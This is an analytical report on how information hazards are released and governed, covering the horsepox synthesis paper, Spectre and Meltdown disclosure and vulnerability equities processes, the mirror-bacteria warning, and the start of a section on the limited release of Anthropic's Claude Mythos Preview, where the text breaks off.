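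Even if Evans's argument is right, it is a stronger case for telling the authorities than for publishing the method. The WHO's committee knew in November 2016 that the synthesis had worked, and the public knew in 2017. By January 2018 the idea hazard was already public, and the remaining question was how much detail to add. Publishing the method had the real benefit of letting other scientists check the result, but officials hardly needed it to see that their assumptions about smallpox were out of date.

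It is harder to say how much the paper increased the risk. Noyce and Evans stressed that such work takes advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. Berger and colleagues largely agreed, though they thought that well-resourced groups with poxvirus experience might be able to repeat the work. Many others, they thought, lacked the skill. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. But Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, identifies him as the academic editor who had handled the paper, so he was also defending his own decision.

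DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, had no such stake. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* summarises their conclusion that the work would not substantially raise the risks, particularly of misuse by inexperienced people. Gronvall works at the centre that Inglesby directs, so even close colleagues disagreed.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A small increase in risk can still matter if the harm is enormous. Suppose the paper raised the chance of a smallpox outbreak by one in 100,000, and the outbreak would kill ten million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, which is a lot to risk for a vaccine that may never reach the market. But the one in 100,000 is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the true increase. It might be far smaller if the defenders are right that only expert groups could use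 the paper and that those groups could have managed without it.

The argument led to no settled practice. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus. In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz (2020) complained that almost nobody took notice.

### What the WHO has done since

Outside smallpox, the WHO can bring experts together, publish guidance and urge governments to act. Its constitution also allows the World Health Assembly to adopt treaties, but these bind only the countries that accept them. No such treaty gives the WHO a say over scientific papers.

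In September 2022 the WHO issued its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which lists the reconstruction of extinct pathogens as a concern. It offers governments, research institutions, funders and publishers principles, checklists and other tools for laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research. Countries are free to ignore it. If it had existed in 2016, it might have prompted the University of Alberta to ask about publication as well as containment, but PLOS ONE would still have been free to publish.

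A technical advisory group on dual-use research has supported this work since January 2024. The WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* describes its 20 members as experts who serve in a personal capacity for two years and may not take instructions from any government. They advise the WHO on risks, gaps and priorities. Their terms of reference do not include ruling on manuscripts, and editors have no right to send them any, though the WHO could presumably ask for their opinion on a disputed paper.

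The WHO does not appear to have published a count of the countries that have changed their laws or policies because of the framework. Its tool for evaluating implementation was still "forthcoming" in February 2026, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes one modest follow-up, an online meeting that introduced 66 scientists and experts in India to the framework. That may be a sensible first step, but it falls far short of creating an authority that reviews experiments.

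Journals have no common approach either. The WHO's February document says that there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that journals screen papers voluntarily and unevenly. In September 2025 the WHO met publishers and editors to compare their methods, which include declarations by authors, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that the participants defined such research differently and saw alternative routes to publication as a weak point.

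### The American withdrawal

The WHO now has to do this work with much less money. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and other governments reduced their contributions too. The WHO's basic budget for 2026 and 2027 was cut by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The headquarters went from 76 departments to 34, and the organisation lost about a quarter of the staff it had at the start of 2025 (2,371 of 9,401).

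China has filled only part of the gap. It now pays the largest membership dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary donations were still low in 2025. China also promised an extra $500 million over five years, but Newtalk found no record of any payment 17 months later.

These figures cover the whole organisation and do not show what happened to its work on dual-use research. That work is fairly cheap, and the WHO has continued some of it. The publishers' meeting and the February 2026 guidance both came after Trump's order. The absence of the American government may matter more than the money, because a WHO recommendation on a disputed paper would now carry less weight in Washington, which funds much of this research.

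Even the WHO's special authority over smallpox has become less secure. One of the two variola repositories belongs to the CDC in Atlanta, so inspections and research approvals there depend on the cooperation of the United States, which has left the organisation. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the matter by 2029. Unless the United States rejoins, it will have no vote on what should happen to its own stock.

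## The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, 2017 to 2018: companies choose whom to tell

On 3 January 2018, about two weeks before PLOS ONE published the horsepox paper, the public learned of Spectre and Meltdown, serious design flaws in most modern processors. The flaws allowed a program to read parts of a computer's memory that it should not have had access to, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Cloud services were especially exposed because they run different customers' programs on the same machine. The chip makers had known since June 2017. They and a few other companies decided whom to tell and when to publish, and no public body had a say.

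Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for flaws, discovered Spectre and Meltdown in 2017, according to *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*, an account by an American law firm. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria, the German company Cyberus Technology and the American cryptographer Paul Kocher also independently found one or both flaws. Experts had discussed the underlying problem as early as 1995, but it received little attention for two decades. Several groups then found the flaws at about the same time, much as rediscoveries in Chrome and Android tend to come soon after the first report, and a hostile group could have been working on the same idea.

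### How coordinated disclosure works

The companies followed coordinated disclosure, which Manion (2018) explained to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*. He led vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that works closely with the US government and had handled such cases for 30 years.

Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the maker of the product or to a coordinator. The maker checks that the flaw is real and how serious it is, then develops and tests a fix. Meanwhile, the finder and the maker agree on a publication date, usually within 90 days. If the maker does nothing, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. On the agreed date, they publish the flaw together with the fix so that users can protect themselves. Manion considers this largely a solved problem when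 there is one finder and one maker.

Coordinating disclosure is much harder when many companies have to act. A coordinator such as CERT/CC works out whose products have the flaw, passes on the report and tries to get everyone to accept the same date, but it cannot order anyone to wait. It normally starts with the companies that can remove the flaw, then tells those that build on their products, and in rare cases warns the operators of critical infrastructure before the public. Sometimes a coordinator delays telling a company because that company's own policy would make it publish too soon.

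None of this needs a treaty. A maker can usually repair its product for customers in every country, and it wants to because an attack would hurt its business. Finders get public credit for cooperating. Two international standards describe how companies should receive and handle reports of flaws, and CERT/CC sometimes shares reports with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to reach more makers. The H5N1 researchers had no such option, because the flu virus has no manufacturer that could issue a fix.

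### A long embargo among a few companies

The affected companies coordinated the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown themselves. The processor companies Intel, AMD and Arm had to act first. Fixes also required changes to operating systems, so Microsoft, Google and Apple had to know, and the large cloud companies needed time to protect their customers. The embargo lasted at least six months, about twice the customary period. Hints appeared publicly from November 2017, and the news broke six days before the planned date.

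Manion still called the process "reasonably successful". Competitors had worked together, and the big software and cloud companies could protect many users at once. But he thought the makers had tried too hard to prevent a leak, and many organisations had no time to prepare. One fix also stopped certain computers with AMD chips from starting, and the first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributed these faults to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, to the short notice.

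The leaders of the two congressional committees that looked into the case similarly argued, in a letter to CERT/CC, that late notice can make a flaw more dangerous for companies that must test fixes extensively before applying them (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*).

The more people who know about a flaw before it is published, the more who can leak it, so a long embargo is hard to keep when many organisations have been told. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in any month, independently of the others. Twenty organisations would then have a 55% chance of keeping it for six months. A hundred would have only a 5% chance of keeping it for six months, but a 61% chance of keeping it for one. The 0.5% is invented, but the arithmetic supports Manion's advice that cases with many parties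 need shorter embargoes.

CERT/CC normally tells more companies than the chip makers did. Out of tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had notified. This suggests the chip makers could have told more people. But most of those cases were far less interesting than a flaw in nearly everyone's computer, and Manion doubted that a secret of this size could be kept through a long embargo.

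### What the Senate hearing established

Congress wanted to know why the government had learned of the flaws from the news. SecurityWeek reported that early in 2018 a House committee asked seven companies when they had notified CERT/CC and who had proposed the embargo. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned 12 companies and held a hearing on 11 July.

The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January, and that no maker had asked CERT/CC for help, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But the chip makers had told numerous Chinese companies. i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* says witnesses thought those companies had probably informed Chinese officials and intelligence agencies. Bay News 9 (2018), a Florida television station, quoted Senator Bill Nelson calling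 it "totally unacceptable" that Chinese customers knew months before the US government.

The hearing therefore established that Chinese companies had a head start. That their government had one too was an inference, though a reasonable one.

The makers' rule for choosing whom to tell produced this result without anyone having to favour China. Under coordinated disclosure, makers first tell those who can do something about a flaw. A Chinese company that builds computers or runs a cloud service can install and test a fix, but a ministry or an intelligence agency usually can't. Witnesses also said there was no good way to organise a repair on this scale without the Chinese government finding out.

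Makers have other reasons not to tell governments. Each extra recipient may leak the information, and a government may be both an important customer and a regulator. A company that tells one government also has to explain to the others why it did not tell them. Manion still thought the makers should have warned the US government sooner, and possibly other governments, at least to reduce the surprise. His employer works for that government and coordinates disclosures, so he had some stake in this. But operators of power stations and hospitals had to respond on 3 January without anyone ready to advise them, which supports his case regardless of his stake.

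Microsoft gives certain governments notice of flaws five days before publication, but this arrangement would not have helped. Publication was planned for 9 January, so those governments would have heard on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public.

Manion did not want a single worldwide coordinator because he thought it could not cope with the number of cases. He suggested a more formal network of coordinators, or of the national teams that respond to computer attacks. Another possibility was an organisation or business sufficiently independent of any one government. All of these would need the trust of companies that are wary of governments for a specific reason.

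### How the US government decides about its own flaws

Governments use undisclosed flaws to spy on and disrupt their adversaries. A company that warns a government about a flaw must therefore trust it to use the warning only for defence. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret.

The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes it in detail. The board that decides whether to disclose a flaw includes officials from the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. OODA Loop, a security news site, explains that Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security might favour disclosure, while Defense and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want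 to keep a flaw secret.

An agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which the NSA runs although it is one of the main users of such flaws. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

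If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, members review that decision every year, or within one business day of learning that another state or criminals are using the flaw. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

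A revised 2017 charter requires the board to put the public's interest and the safety of critical systems first, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw and what the agencies would gain from it. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The charter has no formula for combining these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubted in *Zero Day* that the board could estimate the risk well, because even a maker often doesn't know which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

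The board is fast and has better threat intelligence than any academy or journal, but it lacks independence. Several voters have a use for the flaw, so the result may depend mainly on how many seats each side has.

### Published figures and the charge of secrecy

Agencies also do not have to submit flaws to the process if they bought them under a confidentiality agreement or received them from a foreign government on similar terms. They report the number of these exclusions to the other members, but not to the public. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to several customers will ask for confidentiality, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already have, which are among the most dangerous to keep secret.

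For years officials said only that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws reviewed. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gave the first public numbers. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws. The board had reviewed 29 for the first time that year and had kept the other ten secret in earlier years. The office did not say how many flaws the government withheld. It also could not say how many of the 39 the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

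If the board had disclosed exactly 90% of new flaws at first review, in line with the 90% claim, its 29 disclosures would imply that it retained about three that year. The ten flaws released from the older stock would then equal about three years of retentions. The government may have been clearing its stock, or it may have kept a larger share of flaws in earlier years, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many it withheld.

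An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the document, complained to Zero Day that outsiders don't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how often an appeal decides the matter. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that until 2013 the NSA alone had reviewed the flaws it held, although the rules required a wider process. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out that a president could reverse the preference for disclosure, since most of the process is policy, not law. Soghoian (2026) wrote that the scales are tilted, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a post about weaknesses in widely used encryption that AI companies had disclosed privately to the government.

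The government disputes this bias. In 2014 the intelligence director's office said that the process favoured disclosure unless there was a clear security or law enforcement need. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the exceptions when he published the 2017 charter. He argued that some retained flaws are needed against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

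Both sides may be right, because the board could disclose nine flaws in ten and still keep the few that matter most. A percentage gives a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one found in every telephone. The critics have no evidence about the flaws the board kept, but only the government could supply it. Publishing a count of retained flaws some years later would probably do the agencies little harm.

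AI may overwhelm the procedure anyway. Healey and Daniel (*After the Flood*, 2026) argue that the procedure must change because of the growing number of flaws found with AI. A board that polls a dozen agencies about each flaw can handle dozens of flaws a year, but hardly thousands.

### Britain's version

In Britain, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose a flaw. It published its process for these decisions, the equities process, in November 2018. A technical panel examines a flaw first, then an Equity Board, and hard cases can go to an oversight committee. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs that committee and has the final say. The default is to disclose, and officials have 12 months to review each decision to keep a flaw secret, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

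The final decision thus rests with an official whose main job is defence, rather than with a vote among agencies. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement from a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that nearly all the people who decide come from the intelligence world. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, answered in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that separation would make things worse, because the other agencies would keep looking for flaws while the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less influence. This is a fair argument for including defenders in the decisions, but it does not explain why outsiders should be excluded.

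Britain has an outside check that the American process lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, began to oversee the British process at GCHQ's request. Regulations gave this oversight a legal basis in December 2022, according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the commissioner's office. Inspectors had already attended a board meeting in 2019, and the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* found the individual decisions careful and based on evidence. But it questioned whether GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret, and asked for better oversight by ministers.

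If others find 5.7% of secret flaws each year, as estimated earlier, keeping one flaw secret looks fairly safe. But the combined risk grows with the number kept. With ten, there is a 44% chance that somebody else finds at least one within the year, and with 50 the chance is 95%. A board that judges each flaw by itself can therefore make a series of sensible decisions and still end up with a stock in which somebody else will almost certainly find a flaw. The 5.7% estimate also dates from before AI tools made discovery easier.

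The commissioner checks how GCHQ decides but does not make the decisions, and the oversight covers only Britain. If British officials keep secret a flaw in a product used worldwide, foreign users are exposed to the risk but have no representation.

### Laws that require makers to tell governments

In 2017 a company could decide whether to tell a government about a flaw. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it and no fix exists. The ministry can therefore learn about a flaw months before the public does, and the ordinary practice of coordinated disclosure does not prevent it from sharing the information with the intelligence services.

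The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws since 11 September 2026, but only the much smaller group that attackers are already exploiting. It also covers severe security incidents. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal test for exploitation as "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw in somebody's system without the owner's permission. A maker that sells in the EU must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes similar duties for organisations that look after open-source software, if they take part in developing a product.

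The report goes through a common platform, which was running by mid-September according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The national response team in the maker's home country receives it, normally at the same time as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That team passes it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale. For popular software, 27 national teams could have the report within days, possibly before there is a fix. The first team may delay sharing for security reasons, but only in exceptional cases.

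Wide sharing is easier to defend here than in the Chinese case, because at least one attacker already knows the flaw. A leaked report can still help other attackers. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 27 teams would have a 13% chance of leaking a given report within a month.

The United States has chosen a voluntary system for flaws that AI tools find. In July 2026 the government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of these flaws, removes duplicates and helps decide which fixes are urgent. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It sends the reports to makers through a platform at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, the coordinator the chip makers had left out. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven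 Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says the clearinghouse does not replace ordinary disclosure. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, though the clearinghouse could help organisations set priorities. Companies may also hesitate to report unfixed flaws to a body that the Pentagon supports.

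If the chip makers found Spectre today and told the same Chinese companies, those companies would probably have to inform their ministry within two days. European authorities would hear nothing until there was evidence of an attack, and the US government would find out only if a company volunteered the information. The chip makers could keep the flaws from the Chinese government by not telling Chinese companies, but then those companies' customers, in China and elsewhere, would have no protection ready when the flaws became public.

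## Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026: scientists publish a warning before the hazard exists

Mirror bacteria would be artificial bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, as a left hand mirrors a right. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them.

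Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years. In 2017, chip makers kept quiet about a flaw in products they had already sold, and they could prepare a fix. The biologists who came to fear mirror bacteria had only an argument that an admired research goal was a terrible idea, and they had to decide whether to make that argument publicly.

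### Five years of private discussion

In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that funders in the United States, China and Germany later supported work in the field. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the meeting, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present.

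Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out the danger briefly in print after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. *Wired* magazine mentioned it in 2010, but hardly anyone had followed it up.

Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began to fund Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity questions, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and founding member of the NSABB, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he asked could find one. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Open Philanthropy then brought together specialists in immunity, plants and evolution with researchers who were working towards mirror cells. They spent weeks looking for evidence to refute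 the hypothesis. Vaughn Cooper, a Pittsburgh biologist who took part, said that everyone had tried hard to "shoot it down" and nobody had managed it.

Pooling their judgement in this way guarded against the unilateralist's curse. Thirty-eight people eventually signed the warning. If each had decided alone, with a 5% chance of publishing too soon, there would have been an 86% chance of at least one doing so.

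The group was not neutral, though. A funder that already suspected a catastrophe had helped to assemble it, and those who signed were the people it had persuaded. Their failure to refute the hypothesis still matters, because several of them had a lot to lose. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared a grant to explore mirror life and gave up the work. Glass realised that much of his research over the last 20 years might be leading towards the danger.

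No academy, agency or international organisation had to approve the warning. In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the NSA, the main American science funders, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass told Ornes that they were "trying to not blindside anybody". Governments therefore had advance notice, which the chip makers had not given Washington, but as Glass describes it, the group briefed them as a courtesy and did not ask for permission.

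### What they published and what they left out

*Science* published the warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), on 12 December 2024. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, according to JCVI (Glass's institute). They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not think built-in safeguards would be enough, since a later user could remove them. They asked funders to refuse such projects and governments to consider controls on a few key components and on the sale of certain materials. They wanted no new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

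Drew Endy and Tom Inglesby, who had criticised the publication of the horsepox synthesis, were among the authors. The two positions are consistent, because in 2018 they had objected to the publication of a finished method and to how late others had heard of it, and the new paper warned people before anyone had a method.

A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. It had 24 authors, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*. At the front of the *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, they explained why they had released it but gave no rule for what to leave out. They justified the release by arguing that the report offered "very little actionable information" to anyone who wanted to cause harm in the near term, because success within a decade would take a large team, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers.

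Redaction would have achieved little, since there was no working recipe to remove. But the report brings together knowledge that had been scattered. Glass said the chemists had not known how far the cell builders had got, and the cell builders had not known about the chemists. Both groups can learn from the report how close they are, which makes it a good warning and, at least in principle, also a guide. Inglesby had made much the same complaint about the horsepox paper.

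### Whether a warning was wise

The scientists went public for two reasons. First, researchers were already working towards mirror bacteria with their funders' support, and would probably succeed within decades if nobody objected. Unaware of the danger, these researchers might also make the bacteria hardier so that they were easier to work with. Second, hostile groups cannot build a mirror bacterium by themselves today, so governments have a chance to set up controls while building one is still hard.

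Private letters from the group might have reached all of the few scientists whose goal was to create mirror bacteria, but not the far larger number whose work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells brings that goal closer. It is also hard to see how a government could restrict the sale of a laboratory material for decades without telling anyone why.

The objection to publishing is that a warning gives attackers the idea, as American alarm about bioterrorism once did for al-Qaeda. The authors accepted that their report "inevitably draws attention" to a destructive possibility. At a public discussion in 2025, Relman answered that nobody who reads about the risk now can "go and make it by next week" (Stanford CISAC, *Health Policy Forum*). That is convincing for now, but the report will still be available in 20 years, when a much smaller team may be able to make mirror bacteria. The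 case for openness therefore depends on having controls in place before the work becomes easy.

The earlier formula for embargoes can be adapted here. Let T be the time governments need to set up controls, and τ the average time until a hostile group could build the organism. If T is five years and τ is 20, the probability that controls come first is exp(−5/20), or 78%. The formula overstates the risk in the next few years, because it assumes a constant risk and the present risk is close to zero. But 78% may be too high for other reasons. Five years is quick for an international agreement, and James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that estimates of 10 to 30 years do not really allow for help from very advanced AI. He expected that help to be limited, since most of the remaining work is trial and error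 in the laboratory.

Some scientists think the danger itself is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared the proposal to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Other critics point out that some natural carbohydrates exist in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system can recognise each.

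If the sceptics are right, the warning resembles the milk paper as Leitenberg saw it, because the main harm would come from an overreaction, in this case the loss of useful research. Nobody can settle the question completely without building the organism. But the critics want experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues also recommended, and both sides could learn from the results. On defence, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that researchers may have found a way to detect mirror life.

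Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who had no part in the project, called the disclosure "a role model of responsible science". It is probably the best-prepared release decision among these cases. But the group had the unusual advantage that nobody else was about to publish first. Its members could take nearly three years after Esvelt's talk with Relman because they did not expect a rival to build a mirror bacterium in that time.

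### What institutions recommended, and whom it binds

Scientists responded first. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors reported this in the online magazine Think Global Health and said that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that summer to discuss the science, and the organisers planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. All of this is voluntary, so a signatory who changed their mind would break no law, though their reputation would suffer somewhat.

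In July 2025 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The committee's independent experts advise UNESCO, and their recommendations do not bind its member states. In a concept note for its work on synthetic biology, the committee drew on UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which is also non-binding and includes an article on protecting the environment and the biosphere.

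An earlier case gives some idea of what such advice can do. In 2015 the same committee urged scientists to edit the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and to make no changes that descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015). Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court punished him under Chinese law. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, still thinks that international guidance on genome editing has largely held. Smith, however, concludes from the episode that a norm is too weak if it allows researchers to go right up to the forbidden step, and that the line has to come earlier.

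Government advisers have mostly agreed with the warning. Smith said that the British government had written notes concluding that the world should prevent the creation of mirror life, and that a German expert committee had endorsed the analysis of the risks. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, described the proposed moratorium in a short 2025 report but did not endorse it. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief, *Mirror Life*, calling for international guardrails well before anyone could create such an organism. The US National Academies had begun an independent study by mid-2025. Its conclusions would be advice, as is usual with academies, and none of the other documents binds laboratories either.

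Research funders have more practical power. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have announced that they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. Their refusal affects only people who want their money, but it may be enough for a while. Smith reports estimates that building a mirror bacterium from today's starting point would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Hardly anyone could finance a project of this size without a government or a major foundation noticing, whereas a small company could pay for the horsepox synthesis. This control will weaken if costs fall.

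Agreement is also much harder to reach when a restriction means giving up possible benefits. Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea, yet *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving more difficult than one might think. The main dispute is about whether to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others would stop before that point, because they think the path from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell could be fairly short. Zhu and others want to continue, because a mirror ribosome might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Smith admits that nobody knows how long that path is, and that if it is long, making a mirror ribosome might be sensible.

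### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states, already prohibits biological weapons. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Because the ban depends on purpose and applies whatever the agent's origin, it would cover a mirror bacterium built as a weapon. This is an advantage over a list of named pathogens, which could omit horsepox, for example.

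But anyone enforcing the ban has to judge intentions, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start and still ran a large secret weapons programme. Members negotiated over a verification system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

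The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit, which member states created in 2006, started with three people, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs several hundred. The unit, based in Geneva, organises meetings, helps countries with their national laws and collects annual declarations about laboratories and outbreaks, which many members do not send. It has no staff to assess individual manuscripts or a new field such as mirror biology.

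Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed a scientific advisory body for years. At a review conference in December 2022, they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, whose tasks included designing a way to follow scientific developments. Governments disagreed about whether every member should have a seat or a smaller group of experts should do the work, and some tied the question to other demands, such as verification. Members came close to a compromise in December 2024, but it failed because decisions need consensus. Talks in 2025 did not settle the matter, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

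An advisory body could tell governments how seriously to take mirror bacteria, and it might notice the next such risk sooner than a foundation and a worried biologist noticed this one. It could not have told *Science* whether to print the warning, because the convention binds states and reaches a laboratory or a journal only through the laws they pass. The convention's ban also does not apply to peaceful work, such as using mirror bacteria to manufacture drugs or publishing a method so that others can check it. It therefore does not cover well-meaning researchers, who were the first worry in the technical report. Another article commits members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, so a government could cite the treaty against a restriction as well as for one.

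Smith mentions several treaties as encouraging precedents. One, from the late 1970s, prohibits altering the environment as a weapon, for instance by manipulating the weather, and governments agreed to it long before the technology existed. But it too bans a hostile use and does not restrict civilian research. The Montreal Protocol, which he also cites, is a closer model because it restricts named substances that damage the ozone layer, whatever their use. A similar agreement on mirror biology would have to name the components that nobody may make, and scientists do not yet agree on whether the ribosome should be one of them. Greely considers the legal side "even harder than the biology", because treaties take years, governments don't trust each other much, and they have no good way to enforce what they sign.

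## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: AI institutes test a model whose release is limited

In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic had to decide whether to release a finished AI model, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were writing about something nobody could make yet. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but chose not to offer it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure.

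Such a model is an unusual information hazard because it can produce thousands of findings that, unlike those in a paper, reviewers cannot read before release. Whoever decides on its release has to guess what users will ask it to do. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text.

### Who received the model and who decided

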